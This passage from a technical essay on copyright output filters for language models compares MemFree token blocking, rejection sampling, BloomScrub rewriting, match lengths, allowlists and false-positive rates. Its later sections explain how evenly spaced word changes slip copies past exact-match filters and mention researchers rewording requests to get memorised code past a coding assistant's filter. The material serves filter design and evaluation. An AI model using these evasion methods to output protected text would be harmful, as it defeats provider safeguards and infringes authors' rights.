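Suppose the filter holds eight-word runs from *The Green Ledger*, and the model has written "The lighthouse keeper counted the gulls each". The model gives "morning" a probability of 97%, "day" 2% and all other words together 1%. "Morning" would complete a listed run, so the software removes it, and the probability of "day" rises to 0.02/0.03, or 67%. If the model writes "day" and then continues the original sentence, the next seven runs all contain "day" and pass. The next match would come at "ledger", the last word of the sentence, which the model might replace with "book". Two of the sixteen words would then differ from the original, and a reader would still recognise the sentence.

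Software that samples only from the most likely tokens should remove forbidden tokens before choosing that set, so that it doesn't run out of candidates. It also needs to check the token it draws. The published code checks tokens from the most likely down and stops at the first permitted one. That is enough for greedy decoding, which Ippolito and colleagues used, but random sampling might draw a forbidden token from further down the list.

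The 10-gram can begin in the user's prompt. In the experiments, the prompts were passages from the training data, so the filter often rejected the first token of the continuation. Rejections were also common around the tenth token, probably because the next nine 10-grams after a change all contain the new token.

### The filter for the Pile

Ippolito and colleagues report that a filter for the Pile takes 1.6 GB if it holds only the repeated 10-grams and 40.5 GB if it holds all of them. The second figure is surprisingly small. At 4.5 characters per token, the Pile has about 180 billion tokens, and the standard Bloom filter formula gives over 200 GB at a collision rate of 1% unless most of the 10-grams are duplicates. A provider planning its own filter should use the formula to estimate the size.

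The main experiments used a filter containing 10-grams that occurred at least ten times in the Pile. When prompted with 30,000 passages from its training data, a 6-billion-parameter model reproduced more than 12,000 of the continuations exactly without the filter, and four with it. Those four occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile, so they were not in the filter.

The check takes very little time. Most 50-token continuations needed fewer than five changes. The filter rejected more than 50 candidate tokens in 12.6% of continuations, and 1,111 in the worst case, which would take about 6 milliseconds. In a later test by He and colleagues, MemFree ran on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The first token appeared after 186 milliseconds instead of 181, and generation speed didn't change. But the blocklist was a single retrieved passage, so the test doesn't measure how long it takes to search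 a large index.

### The effect on the model's answers

Ippolito and colleagues report that MemFree has no observable impact on the model's performance. They checked the reference answers from standard tests for 10-grams in the filter, but did not have the model do the tests with the filter on. In most of the tests, 1% to 3% of the 10-grams matched, and collisions alone would account for 1%. But a long answer contains many 10-grams. Of the reference summaries of American bills, 88.6% contained at least one match, so the model could not have given them word for word with the filter on. The share was 18.5% for one set of news summaries and about 1% for short answers to questions.

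Russian text had the highest match rate, with matches in 99.6% of the answers in one test. The model's vocabulary came from English, so a Russian word takes several tokens, and ten tokens may be only a few words. A provider that serves several languages should count words or characters instead of tokens, or set a separate match length for each language.

These counts describe the worst case, since the model can often find another good wording. Zhang and colleagues measured the loss directly, using a match length of six tokens. MemFree lowered the model's score on questions about *New York Times* articles from 47.9% to 45.0%, and on questions about CNN and *Daily Mail* articles from 27.7% to 25.8%. The loss was larger in tests by He and colleagues, who required a strong reduction in copying. MemFree met their target with only one of six pairs of models. With that pair, 37% of the facts in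 its biographies were supported, compared with 53% for their own method.

Collisions make matters worse. At a rate of 1%, MemFree would make about five needless changes in an answer of 500 tokens.

### Damage to names, code and quotations

Changing one token does little harm when the model can use a synonym, but some text has only one correct form. For example, the Pile filter contains the 10-gram "Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974". After "Act of", the model can't write "1974", so it has to give the wrong year or write something else.

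Ippolito and colleagues published examples of text that such a filter had damaged. The California Department of "Fish and Wildlife" became "Fish and Wildife". In a piece of Android code, the filter rejected the end of "finish", so the model wrote "finishing", a command that the program probably doesn't have. An email link gained two stray slashes.

The worst example is a quotation from a Pennsylvania statute on when a court may end a parent's rights. The filter rejected "may" after "The rights of a parent in regard to a child", and the model continued with "are not terminated". This turned a lawful quotation into false legal information, and nothing in the answer would have alerted the reader to the error.

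Ippolito and colleagues suggest using longer n-grams and excluding from the filter sources that the model may quote, such as legal documents and Wikipedia. Both would help, but the name of a law can also occur in a protected novel, so the filter could still block it. For code, names, figures and quotations, it is safer to stop the model than to change a token.

### Rejecting the whole answer

The software can also discard the whole answer instead of changing a token, and generate new ones until one passes. This wastes the text already written, and it works poorly when the model has memorised the passage well. If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.99, the model copies the passage in 60% of attempts, so the software needs 2.5 attempts on average. At 0.999 per token, it needs about 20 attempts. With greedy decoding, the model writes the same answer every time, so every retry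 fails too.

Rejection has the important advantage of leaving better answers than MemFree does. Suppose a user asks how *The Green Ledger* begins. The model has a 90% chance of quoting the opening, a 9% chance of summarising it, and a 1% chance of starting the quotation and then departing from it. If the software rejects every exact quotation, 90% of the remaining answers are summaries. MemFree acts only at the eighth word, and by then the model has started the quotation in 91% of cases. MemFree therefore produces the altered quotation 91% of the time, although it was originally the least likely answer.

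*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes a way to keep this advantage with fewer attempts. The program records each rejected text and lowers the probability of the tokens that lead to it, so later attempts are less likely to produce it again. The permitted answers keep their relative probabilities.

The software can also go back to the start of the match and generate again from there. *Antislop* (2025) describes a program that does this to remove overused phrases such as "voice barely above a whisper". When a banned phrase is complete, the program returns to its first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. In the example, generation would resume at the start of the quotation, where the model could still produce a summary instead. If the same token is picked again, Antislop lets the phrase through to avoid an endless loop. A copyright filter would need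 to return a refusal at that point or set the token's probability to zero. Going back also requires a holding buffer, because the software can't replace text that the user has already seen.

### BloomScrub

BloomScrub, by Zhang and colleagues, has a second language model rewrite the copied parts of a complete answer. The software first uses a Bloom filter of 25-character runs to find quotations from protected texts. If the longest quotation is below a chosen limit, the user gets the answer unchanged. Otherwise, the software instructs the second model to paraphrase the answer and completely rewrite the longest quotation. It then checks the new version and repeats the cycle for up to five rounds. If a long quotation remains, the software can replace the answer with "Sorry, I am unable to respond."

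Zhang and colleagues tested this on 28,000 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on the articles, then had it continue each one from its first 200 tokens. The original version of the model did the rewriting. They measured how many answers contained a quotation of more than 50 or 100 characters from anywhere in the collection, and the longest match with the real continuation. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for relevance, faithfulness to the article and freedom from invented details.

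| Articles and method | Answers with a quotation over 50 characters | Over 100 characters | Longest match, in characters | Relevance | Faithfulness | Freedom from invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, no filter | 62.5% | 20.0% | 542 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| *New York Times*, BloomScrub | 10.9% | 0.0% | 54 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| *New York Times*, BloomScrub with refusals | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
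| CNN and *Daily Mail*, no filter | 58.3% | 22.7% | 314 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| CNN and *Daily Mail*, BloomScrub | 5.6% | 0.1% | 50 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| CNN and *Daily Mail*, BloomScrub with refusals | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The scores for invention rise with refusals because a refusal contains no facts to get wrong. Scores on factual questions went from 47.9% to 47.8% for the *New York Times* and stayed at 27.7% for the other articles. But for the *New York Times*, the correct answers were at most two or three words long. Short answers rarely contain a long quotation, so this test is probably weak evidence of how much rewriting harms longer ones.

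With a limit of 250 characters on quotations, most answers needed no rewriting, while a limit of 50 required around two rounds on average. When the rewriting model received only a general instruction to paraphrase, 16.8% of the *New York Times* answers still had a quotation of more than 50 characters, compared with 10.9% when the quotation was pointed out to it.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. In an example from an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, the model was writing about Ali Hassan al-Majeed, an Iraqi official known as "Chemical Ali". The original answer referred awkwardly to a "chemical nickname", and after two rounds of rewriting it described him as a "chemical engineer". The original also gave political reasons for the delay in his execution, which the second rewrite replaced with the complexity of the trials, without any support in the text. A provider could have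 another model compare the facts in the two versions, but this would further slow the response. Each round of rewriting a 200-token answer already takes four seconds at 50 tokens a second.

### What BloomScrub guarantees

Zhang and colleagues call their method certified. With refusals switched on, no answer contains an exact quotation from the indexed texts that reaches the chosen limit. The guarantee depends on several conditions:

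- The provider has indexed the protected text, and the software normalises spaces, punctuation and capitals in the same way on both sides.
- The filter contains every 25-character run. If the provider saved memory by entering only separate blocks, some quotations of 25 to 48 characters would escape.
- The limit is at least 25 characters.
- The user sees exactly the text that passed the last check.

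The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the second model rewrites, because the software refuses to answer if rewriting fails. Hash collisions can't break the guarantee either, because they only make a quotation look longer than it is, which causes unnecessary rewrites or refusals. After the fifth round, the published algorithm refuses without checking the final rewrite. This may discard an acceptable answer, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

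The guarantee covers only exact quotations that reach a set length. With a limit of 50 characters, an answer could contain twenty quotations of 49 characters, separated by a few new words. Zhang and colleagues accept that removing long quotations is not enough to rule out infringement.

The guarantee also doesn't account for the answers lost to refusals. At least 10.9% of the *New York Times* answers still had a long quotation after rewriting, so the software would have refused to give them. Some of these quotations were hard to avoid. For example, an article about the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has to use the church's name, which is 62 characters long. In the CNN and *Daily Mail* answers, 43.3% of the remaining long quotations contained a long name, compared with 10.5% before rewriting. A list of permitted names would prevent many of these refusals.

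### Choosing an action

The best response to a match depends on what the user wanted and how much text is already on the screen.

Stopping generation at the match is quick and introduces no errors. It suits code completion, where a programmer can finish the line and a changed token might break the program. In a conversation, it leaves a sentence unfinished, and without a buffer the user keeps any copied text that was shown before the match was detected.

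Cutting out the matched passage preserves the rest of the answer. If a user asks for an essay on *The Green Ledger* and the model includes a long extract, the analysis around it is still useful, though little remains if the extract was most of the answer. The software should mark the gap, because the next sentence may refer to the missing words.

Generating the passage again works well when the user wanted information and the model happened to copy protected wording. Going back to the start of the copy is usually better than changing its last token, since the model can then take a different approach. The software could also add an instruction to summarise. Rewriting serves the same purpose but can be done on a finished answer. It needs only the text, so a company that uses another developer's model can do it even if it lacks access to the token probabilities that MemFree requires.

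A short, credited quotation is the best response when the exact words matter, as in a question about a novel's style. The software would keep perhaps 20 words, put them in quotation marks, and name the author and the work. It needs the suffix array to identify the source, and it should copy the words from the listed text in case the model has made a mistake. The provider also needs a licence or a legal exception that covers the quotation, and the software can't reliably judge the user's purpose. The software would also have to count how many words of a work each user has received, because a user who asked for the next 20 words each time could collect a 100,000-word novel in 5,000 requests.

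Refusing the whole answer is appropriate when the user asked only for the protected text, such as the full lyrics of a song. It is also the only safe fallback when other methods fail. But it discards the useful parts of the answer, so the software should first confirm the match with an exact search. Each refusal also shows the user that some of the text is probably on the blocklist, which helps anyone trying to guess the list's contents.

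For a general-purpose assistant, a reasonable sequence is to hold back the latest text, go back to the start of any confirmed copy and prompt the model to summarise instead. If the model copies again, the software can offer a short quotation if the provider has permission, and refuse otherwise.

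## Setting the match length: false positives against misses

How often the filter finds a match depends mostly on the match length. A short match length makes the filter flag common phrases, while a long one lets substantial excerpts through. Designers count the length in characters, tokens or words. In English prose, ten words are about 14 tokens or 60 characters.

### One paragraph at four settings

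Suppose a user asks for a retelling of the first chapter of *The Green Ledger*, and the model writes these 105 words:

> The book is slow at first, but at the end of the day it rewards patience. The lighthouse keeper counted the gulls each morning and wrote the number in a green ledger. In the evenings he read Dickens aloud to them, always starting with "It was the best of times, it was the worst of times". One night the gulls did not come. He went down the iron stair with the lamp in his left hand and the book under his coat, and on the lowest step he found one white feather, quite dry, and pointing inland. After that he kept two sets of figures.

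The model copied two sentences from the novel, one about counting gulls (16 words) and one about the iron stair (34 words). The line from Dickens has been free to use for over a century, but it is in the index because the novel quotes it. "At the end of the day" occurs in many of the listed books. The model wrote the rest of the text itself.

| Match length | What the filter flags | Copied words caught, out of 50 | Free words flagged |
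|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | The idiom, the line from Dickens and both copied sentences | 50 | 18 |
| 10 words | The line from Dickens and both copied sentences | 50 | 12 |
| 25 words | The sentence about the stair | 34 | 0 |
| 50 words | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

With a match length of 50 words, the filter passes an answer that is nearly half copied. Any setting from 13 to 16 words would have sorted this paragraph correctly, but that range wouldn't work for other texts. The preamble to the American Constitution has 52 words, so if a listed novel quotes it, the filter would wrongly block the preamble even at the longest setting in the table. A haiku may have only a dozen words, so a filter set at 13 would let all of it through.

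### What short matches catch

Published books contain text that their authors didn't invent. The copyright page usually warns that "no part of this publication may be reproduced", and many novels add that any resemblance to actual persons is coincidental. If the provider indexes those pages, a filter set at five words will flag the assistant's output when someone asks for help with a copyright notice. It will also prevent the assistant from naming *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, because the title is six words long.

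Code is even more repetitive. The standard loop `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)` has 14 symbols and words, and programmers write it constantly. Licences are a different problem because they are long. The MIT licence, which thousands of free programs include, has more than 150 words, so a filter would block it at any sensible match length.

Chance overlap falls steeply as the required match gets longer. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers listed the sequences a model had memorised, then deleted every 50-token sequence of training data that shared a run of tokens with the list. Requiring a shared run of 5 tokens removed about 31% of the data. Requiring 10 tokens removed 1.6%, 20 tokens 0.6%, and 50 tokens 0.05%. Some of the deleted text was probably a real copy of a memorised passage, but about 29%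 of the data shared a run of at least 5 tokens and fewer than 10, and little of that can have been copying.

This is roughly why Ippolito and colleagues chose ten tokens for MemFree. They considered shorter runs too ordinary to count as memorised. They acknowledged that a ten-token match length still blocks some stock phrases, such as the sentence about the quick brown fox, but judged the effect to be small.

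A longer match length stops less copying but does less damage to the model's usefulness. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) compares MemFree at 6 and 12 tokens. Its score for reducing copying fell from 63.0 at 6 tokens to 48.4 at 12, while two scores for usefulness rose, from 47.3 to 53.5 and from 53.9 to 55.8.

### What long matches let through

Real copies are often shorter than 50 words. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the news publishers' lawsuits against the company, gives 29 and 43 words as the longest verbatim copies identified in users' conversations. A 50-word limit would have missed both. OpenAI already had safeguards that may have stopped longer copies, so these figures may understate what the model would have copied without them.

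A long limit is hardest on authors of short works, since 49 words may be a whole verse and chorus.

### How much ordinary text repeats the web

The best measurements of ordinary overlap come from *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* by Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), who studied how much models repeat existing text when nobody is trying to extract it. They wrote or collected 3,696 prompts for 15 everyday tasks, such as travel blogs, film reviews and tutorials, and gave them to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. They then compared the answers with 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022, and counted any exact match of at least 50 consecutive characters, about eight words, as overlap.

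By this measure, 7% to 15% of the average answer already existed online. Google's Gemini models had the lowest rate and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus the highest. Two collections of real conversations gave similar results. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may differ.

Almost every answer contained a match of 30 characters. About 2.5% contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000 characters. If a provider used the whole web as its blocklist and set the match length at 100 characters, or about 16 words, the filter would flag about one answer in 40. It would flag fewer with a blocklist of books, which is far smaller and leaves out most of the web's boilerplate.

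Some of the 50-character matches were clearly idioms, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Others were distinctive, including half a sentence about the frequency of microwaves found on only a handful of pages. To see how much of the overlap was due to memorisation, Aerni and colleagues asked the models to write news articles about events from before and after their training ended. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. This suggests that roughly half of the overlap in news writing is ordinary journalistic language, although a model can also reuse sentences from older stories when it writes about a new event.

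Overlap varies greatly with the task. Explanatory writing had 3 to 10 times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged over 27%. Six of the nine longest matches contained code. A match length that suits an assistant that writes stories may therefore be too short for one that answers factual questions.

Human writing repeats less text from the web than model output does. Aerni and colleagues ran the same search on stories and explanations from Reddit and on film reviews from IMDb, all posted after the models' training. The median human text had no 50-character match, while the median overlap for some models was as high as 7.5%. Film reviews were an exception, with a median overlap of zero but an average above 7%. Of the 135 reviews that overlapped by at least 80%, 122 were copies of other people's reviews. A provider that tests its match length on human writing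 will probably underestimate how often the filter flags its model's output.

### Ordinary text and a growing blocklist

Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, found that a longer blocklist did not flag more innocent text. Vijayavallabh had expected it to, since every added book brings more phrases that someone might write independently. The paper proposes a rival method, which chooses among drafts from a model trained without the protected works. The finding is more believable because Vijayavallabh tested the blocklist partly to show its weakness.

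The test used three lists of passages, mostly from English novels. With runs of ten tokens, the filter blocked 0.000% of the tokens in ordinary text when the list had 758 passages, and 0.140% when it had 4,935 or 9,870. With runs of eight tokens, it blocked 0.000% with the shortest list and 0.147% with each of the other two.

Vijayavallabh also ran the filter on a model trained to memorise protected passages. Without the filter, the model reproduced 41.9% of the words in those passages in near-verbatim stretches of at least 20 words. The filter cut this to 2.0% while intervening at only about 1% of the tokens, and it never intervened on 850 ordinary prompts.

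These results are encouraging for a blocklist, but damage rose between the first list and the second, and it stayed flat over only one doubling of the list's size. The largest list held 2.24 million runs, about as many as 22 novels of 100,000 tokens. The library of 100,000 books in earlier examples has almost 10 billion runs, about 4,500 times as many, and one doubling is too little evidence to safely predict the damage at that size.

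Shortening the match length from ten tokens to eight made very little difference, so the filter was probably blocking a few long passages that the books share with other texts, such as well-known quotations. If the matches had been short idioms, the shorter length should have added many more. Long shared passages would also explain why 850 prompts produced no interventions despite a rate of 0.140%, which is 0.7 tokens in an average 500-token answer. The lack of interventions may also be because the prompts were run against a shorter list. If long shared passages are the main cause, an allowlist should prevent most of the false positives.

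Zero flags in 850 prompts is also limited evidence that false positives are rare. By a standard rule of thumb, if an event doesn't occur in $n$ trials, its true rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Here the limit is 0.35%, or one prompt in 283. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, a provider would need to run about 30,000 ordinary prompts without a flag. The experiment also included no lyrics, complete poems or code, for which the match length is hardest to set.

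### Why most flags can be wrong

Copying of any particular set of works is rare in normal use, so even an accurate filter can be wrong about most of what it flags. An expert for OpenAI searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim copies. A filter that caught all 24 and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the other conversations would raise about 2,000 false flags, so only about 1 flag in 84 would be correct.

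In general, if $c$ is the share of conversations that contain a copy, $r$ is the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ is its false-positive rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{c\,r}{c\,r + (1 - c)\,f}$$

For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the rate of copying, which here is 1 in 830,000 conversations. Even a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 conversations is hard to achieve. A conversation with a single 500-token answer contains 491 runs of ten tokens, so to meet that rate the filter may wrongly flag only about one run in 5 million.

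The result changes quickly if copying is more common:

| Copies in 20 million conversations | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2,000 | 1.2% |
| 240 | 2,000 | 10.7% |
| 2,400 | 2,000 | 54.5% |
| 24,000 | 2,000 | 92.3% |

A filter would probably face a higher rate than 24 in 20 million. The expert counted copies that had got past OpenAI's safeguards. If those safeguards had stopped 99 of every 100 copies, the model would have produced 2,400 without them, and more than half of the flags would be right. The search also covered only the works in the lawsuits, and a filter for all books, songs and newspapers would find more. Finally, the publishers dispute the sample. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) accuses OpenAI of failing to preserve output logs. It asks the court to bar the company from relying on the 20 million conversations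 and to find that the logs show, or would have shown, substantial and systematic copying.

The harm done by wrong flags depends on how the company responds to them. If the software only has the model reword a sentence, 2,000 flags in 20 million conversations do little harm. If an employee spends two minutes reviewing each flag, the company pays for 67 hours of work to find 24 copies. Suspending users automatically would be indefensible, because nearly all the flags are wrong.

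A second search of the protected texts removes hash collisions, but it can't remove these errors, because the matching words really are in a listed book. The provider needs a separate check for whether the words are free to use. If that check removed 95% of the wrong flags and kept all the right ones, about one in five of the remaining flags (24 of 124) would be right.

### Allowlists

An allowlist contains text that the model may repeat, such as book titles, statutes, software licences and famous old quotations. It removes the longest false positives, which no match length can remove. In the example, adding the first sentence of *A Tale of Two Cities* to the allowlist would leave only the idiom as a false positive at a match length of five words, and none at ten.

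The software should subtract allowed text from a match and count the words that remain. If the model copies a 40-word paragraph that includes a 12-word line from Dickens, the match counts as 28 words. If the software dismissed the whole match, a novelist who quoted Dickens would lose protection for the sentences around the quotation.

Someone has to maintain the allowlist, and broad entries cause misses. A provider might allow all song titles so that the assistant can discuss music, but a title is often also a line in the chorus. The assistant could then repeat a song's best-known line any number of times. Allowing each title only once or twice per answer would be safer.

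### Giving rare phrases more weight

The software could also treat six unusual words as stronger evidence of copying than six common ones. It would count how often each matching run occurs in a large collection of ordinary text and ignore or discount the frequent ones. It would give almost no weight to "at the end of the day" and full weight to "keeper counted the gulls each morning".

Famous protected text is also common. Thousands of websites reproduce the lyrics of a hit song, so a simple count could not distinguish those lyrics from an idiom. Models also memorise such passages best, so a filter that exempted every frequent phrase would miss the protected text they are most likely to copy.

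The neighbouring words help distinguish an idiom from a line of a song. Many different words can follow an idiom, but a line of a song is nearly always followed by the same next line. The software can count the different continuations quickly with a suffix array of the reference collection. Prayers and proverbs also have fixed continuations, so the provider would still need an allowlist for them.

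Measuring the text's predictability is less promising. Aerni and colleagues used a small language model to compute perplexity, a score that is higher for more surprising text. The median was 282 for 50-character snippets found on the web and 370 for those that weren't. Because these medians are so close, many distinctive copies would probably score about the same as new text.

### Adding up matches

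A filter can count all the matching words in an answer, not just those in the longest run. Researchers already measure copying both ways. He and colleagues, for example, report the longest common substring, which is the longest single run an answer shares with its source, and the accumulated common substring, which combines the separate runs. In the paragraph about the lighthouse, the longest run copied from the novel is 34 words and the total is 50. A limit on the total would also catch an answer made of many short extracts, which a limit on single runs lets through.

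Only matching runs above a minimum length should count towards the total. If the minimum were five words, a long essay could reach any limit through common idioms alone. The runs should also come from the same work, since using ten stock phrases from ten novels doesn't copy any one of them. Checking that runs share a source requires a suffix array to identify where each one came from.

Limiting the percentage of copied text instead of the total avoids penalizing long answers, but a long answer can then include a copied page and still pass. If 300 words of a 3,000-word answer are copied, the share is only 10%. Checking each paragraph separately mostly solves this. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on choosing training data, removes duplicates this way, deleting a paragraph when more than a set share of its n-grams are already in a Bloom filter. The project first allowed n-grams as short as 5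 tokens, which improved one test score but lowered another, and settled on a minimum of 13 after inspecting the results by hand.

The lighthouse paragraph has 96 runs of ten words, and 35 of them match: 7 from the sentence about the gulls, 3 from Dickens and 25 from the sentence about the stair. That is 36%, which is above any reasonable limit. But the software can compute the share only at the end of the paragraph. In a streamed answer, it would either hold back the whole paragraph or detect the copying after the user had read it.

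### Lyrics, novels and code

The provider can use a shorter match length for songs and poems than for books, because a smaller list gives ordinary text less to match by accident. A list of 100,000 songs with 250 words each has 25 million words, about one three-hundredth of the library of 100,000 books.

Songwriters use everyday language, which limits how short the match length can be. A five-word match such as "I will always love you" may be ordinary writing, since people wrote it in letters long before it was a song. A ten-word match is much more likely to be a copied line. Vijayavallabh didn't test lyrics, so the results for novels may not carry over.

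Code needs a longer match than prose because so much of it is standard. GitHub's Copilot compares about 150 characters at a time. The filter also has to detect which type of text it is checking, because applying the match length for lyrics to everything would wrongly block ordinary prose.

### Quotations and text from the user

Users often paste text into the prompt and want the model to return it. For example, an editor, perhaps working for the author, may ask the model to correct the punctuation in a chapter of a protected novel. A filter that checked only the output would block the corrected chapter.

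When Aerni and colleagues measured verbatim matches, they subtracted from each match the length of its longest stretch that also appeared in the prompt. An 80-character match containing a 60-character stretch from the prompt counted as 20 characters. A live filter could do the same. If a user pasted one page of a novel and asked for the next, the new page would still count in full because it wouldn't be in the prompt.

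The exemption for text in the prompt should cover only what the user typed or uploaded. Pages the assistant fetched from the web are also part of the prompt, and exempting them would remove the protection for news articles. Even with this restriction, a user can paste a paywalled article and have the assistant reformat it for publication. A filter can't determine who has the right to the text, so the provider has to decide whether to allow this.

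An exception for quotation is harder to automate. The filter could allow a run of perhaps 30 words if it is in quotation marks, names the source and forms a small part of a longer discussion. But the model may get the source wrong. Aerni and colleagues found that models credited some quotations correctly, credited others to the wrong person and gave no source for others. The filter should compare the credit with the entry in its own index. It should never allow a passage just because it is in quotation marks, since a user could then ask for the whole chapter in quotation marks.

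### A starting point

For a general-purpose assistant, a reasonable first limit for prose is 25 words in a single run, or 40 words in total from one work, counting only runs of at least ten words. For lyrics and poems, ten words in a single run would be a sensible limit. Before applying both limits, the software should exclude allowed text and text that the user supplied. These numbers are a judgement, and a provider should adjust them after reviewing the flags they produce on its own traffic.

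With these settings, the filter would catch both copied sentences in the lighthouse paragraph and ignore Dickens and the idiom. It would let through the 16-word sentence about the gulls if the model copied nothing else. Copying that sentence might still infringe in the EU, where copyright can protect as few as eleven words. To remove this risk, a provider can lower the limit for single runs to ten words, but the filter would then flag many more famous quotations, official names and standard phrases.

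## Why paraphrased and partial copies pass

An exact-match filter looks for a run of identical tokens, so one changed token in the right place can hide a copy. If each token of a copied passage changes independently with probability $e$, a run of $n$ tokens stays intact with probability

$$(1 - e)^n$$

Changing one token in ten at random leaves 35% of 10-token runs intact, but only 0.5% of 50-token runs. The filter needs just one intact run to detect a copy, so with a short match length it detects more randomly changed copies than these percentages suggest. The table gives the chance that a copied passage of 200 tokens still contains at least one intact run.

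| Tokens changed at random | A run of 10 survives | A run of 25 survives | A run of 50 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 96% |
| 5% | nearly 100% | 99.5% | 55% |
| 10% | nearly 100% | 81% | 8% |
| 20% | 99.6% | 13% | 0.04% |

Evenly spaced changes break up matching runs far more effectively than random ones. Breaking every run of $n$ tokens in a passage of $L$ tokens takes only $L/n$ evenly spaced changes, rounded down. In a 200-token passage, 20 such changes leave no run of 10, and four leave no run of 50. Four changes are 2% of the passage, and random changes at that rate would still leave a run of 50 in 96% of cases.

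Here is the 34-word sentence about the iron stair from *The Green Ledger*, with three words replaced:

> He went down the iron stair with the lantern in his left hand and the book under his jacket, and on the lowest step he saw one white feather, quite dry, and pointing inland.

The copy replaces three of the novelist's words, "lamp", "coat" and "found", and leaves the other 31 unchanged. The longest copied run is nine words, so a filter with a match length of ten finds nothing. Replacing only "coat" would be enough to stay under the 25-word limit suggested for prose, because it leaves runs of 18 and 15 words. Together they come to 33 words, which is also under the suggested 40-word limit on the total.

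Copyright can cover a copy that isn't verbatim. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), a US court said that protection cannot be limited to the exact text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations".

### Near-copies that models write unprompted

A filter such as MemFree can introduce these changes at almost even intervals without anyone asking for them, because it replaces the token that would complete a listed run. Ippolito and colleagues tested this with four GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They gave each model 50 tokens from its training data, blocked listed 10-grams, and compared the next 50 tokens with the original. The models often continued the same passage with small changes, such as a spelling mistake, new punctuation or spacing, or "&" in place of "and".

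They measured resemblance in two ways. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. They counted these in characters and divided by the length of the text. BLEU, a score devised for machine translation, combines the shares of the output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the original. On its scale of 0 to 1, the altered sentence about the stair scores about 0.76, ignoring punctuation.

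MemFree greatly reduced the similarity of outputs that would otherwise have been close copies, but the average BLEU score stayed around 0.6 at every model size. In 0.16% of cases, blocking raised the similarity by more than 0.1. Many of the closest remaining matches were lists of numbers, which copyright would rarely protect.

Ippolito and colleagues also counted near-copies from models running without a filter. When they counted passages with a BLEU score above 0.75, they found up to twice as many memorised passages as when they required all 50 tokens to match exactly. A filter with a shorter match length would have caught some of the extra ones. They chose the threshold by looking at examples, and they warn that it may overcount, since a human reader might not regard every case as a copy, and undercount, since they found clear copies below 0.75. They are wary of using the score in a filter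 because it could cause many false positives. In a separate test, they got memorised code past a commercial coding assistant's filter by rewording their requests.

Blocking did better in a test with popular novels. In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) gave models 200 words from a book and compared the continuation with the author's next 50 words. They scored the match with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them, so it also picks up lightly edited copies. Without a filter, 10.5% of the continuations from Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored above 0.8, compared with 0.6% with MemFree. So a blocked token often leads the model to write something different, and near-copies occur when it returns to the book's wording.

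Near-copies become more common as models grow. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, counted a 50-token continuation as a near-copy if it was at most five token edits from the original. They called a passage extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it. For the largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion parameters, 1.42% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages were extractable verbatim, and at least 2.57% were extractable when near-copies were included. The rate was close to zero for articles written after the model's training.

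Their results for *The Great Gatsby* are more striking. Counting near-copies added 76 extractable passages for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. For 1,289 of those 1,606, the exact text had zero probability under their sampling method. For one passage, an older Llama model produced an exact copy in 14% of attempts and an exact or near-exact copy in at least 72%. A filter that required all 50 tokens to match would have missed at least four in five of those copies. Many of the changes were trivial, such as an extra space beside a dash, and may come from differences between editions.

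In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) trained four models on made-up sequences of 100 tokens together with altered copies. A copy with ten tokens replaced strengthened a model's memory of the original 60% to 65% as much as an exact copy did. A copy with half its tokens replaced had 13% to 19% of the effect. Paraphrases had 13% to 34%, and the effect was larger when they shared more words with the original. The models mostly retained wording, and meaning added little. They had fewer than 3 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

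Training data contains many of these variants. Shilov and colleagues examined passages with 1,000 exact copies in SlimPajama, a large public collection, and found about 4,000 further versions of each within 14 edits. Removing repeated runs of 50 tokens, a common way to clean training data, would leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) calculated that 100 tokens of text would need eight randomly placed replacements to escape this cleaning, but only four if they were evenly spaced. Neither paper tested an output filter, but a model that has learned from many slightly different copies of a song may well produce a version that matches none of them exactly.

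### Catching small edits

A provider can't list every altered version of a protected passage in advance, so the filter has to tolerate differences when it searches. Cooper and colleagues calculated that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions with one or two tokens replaced.

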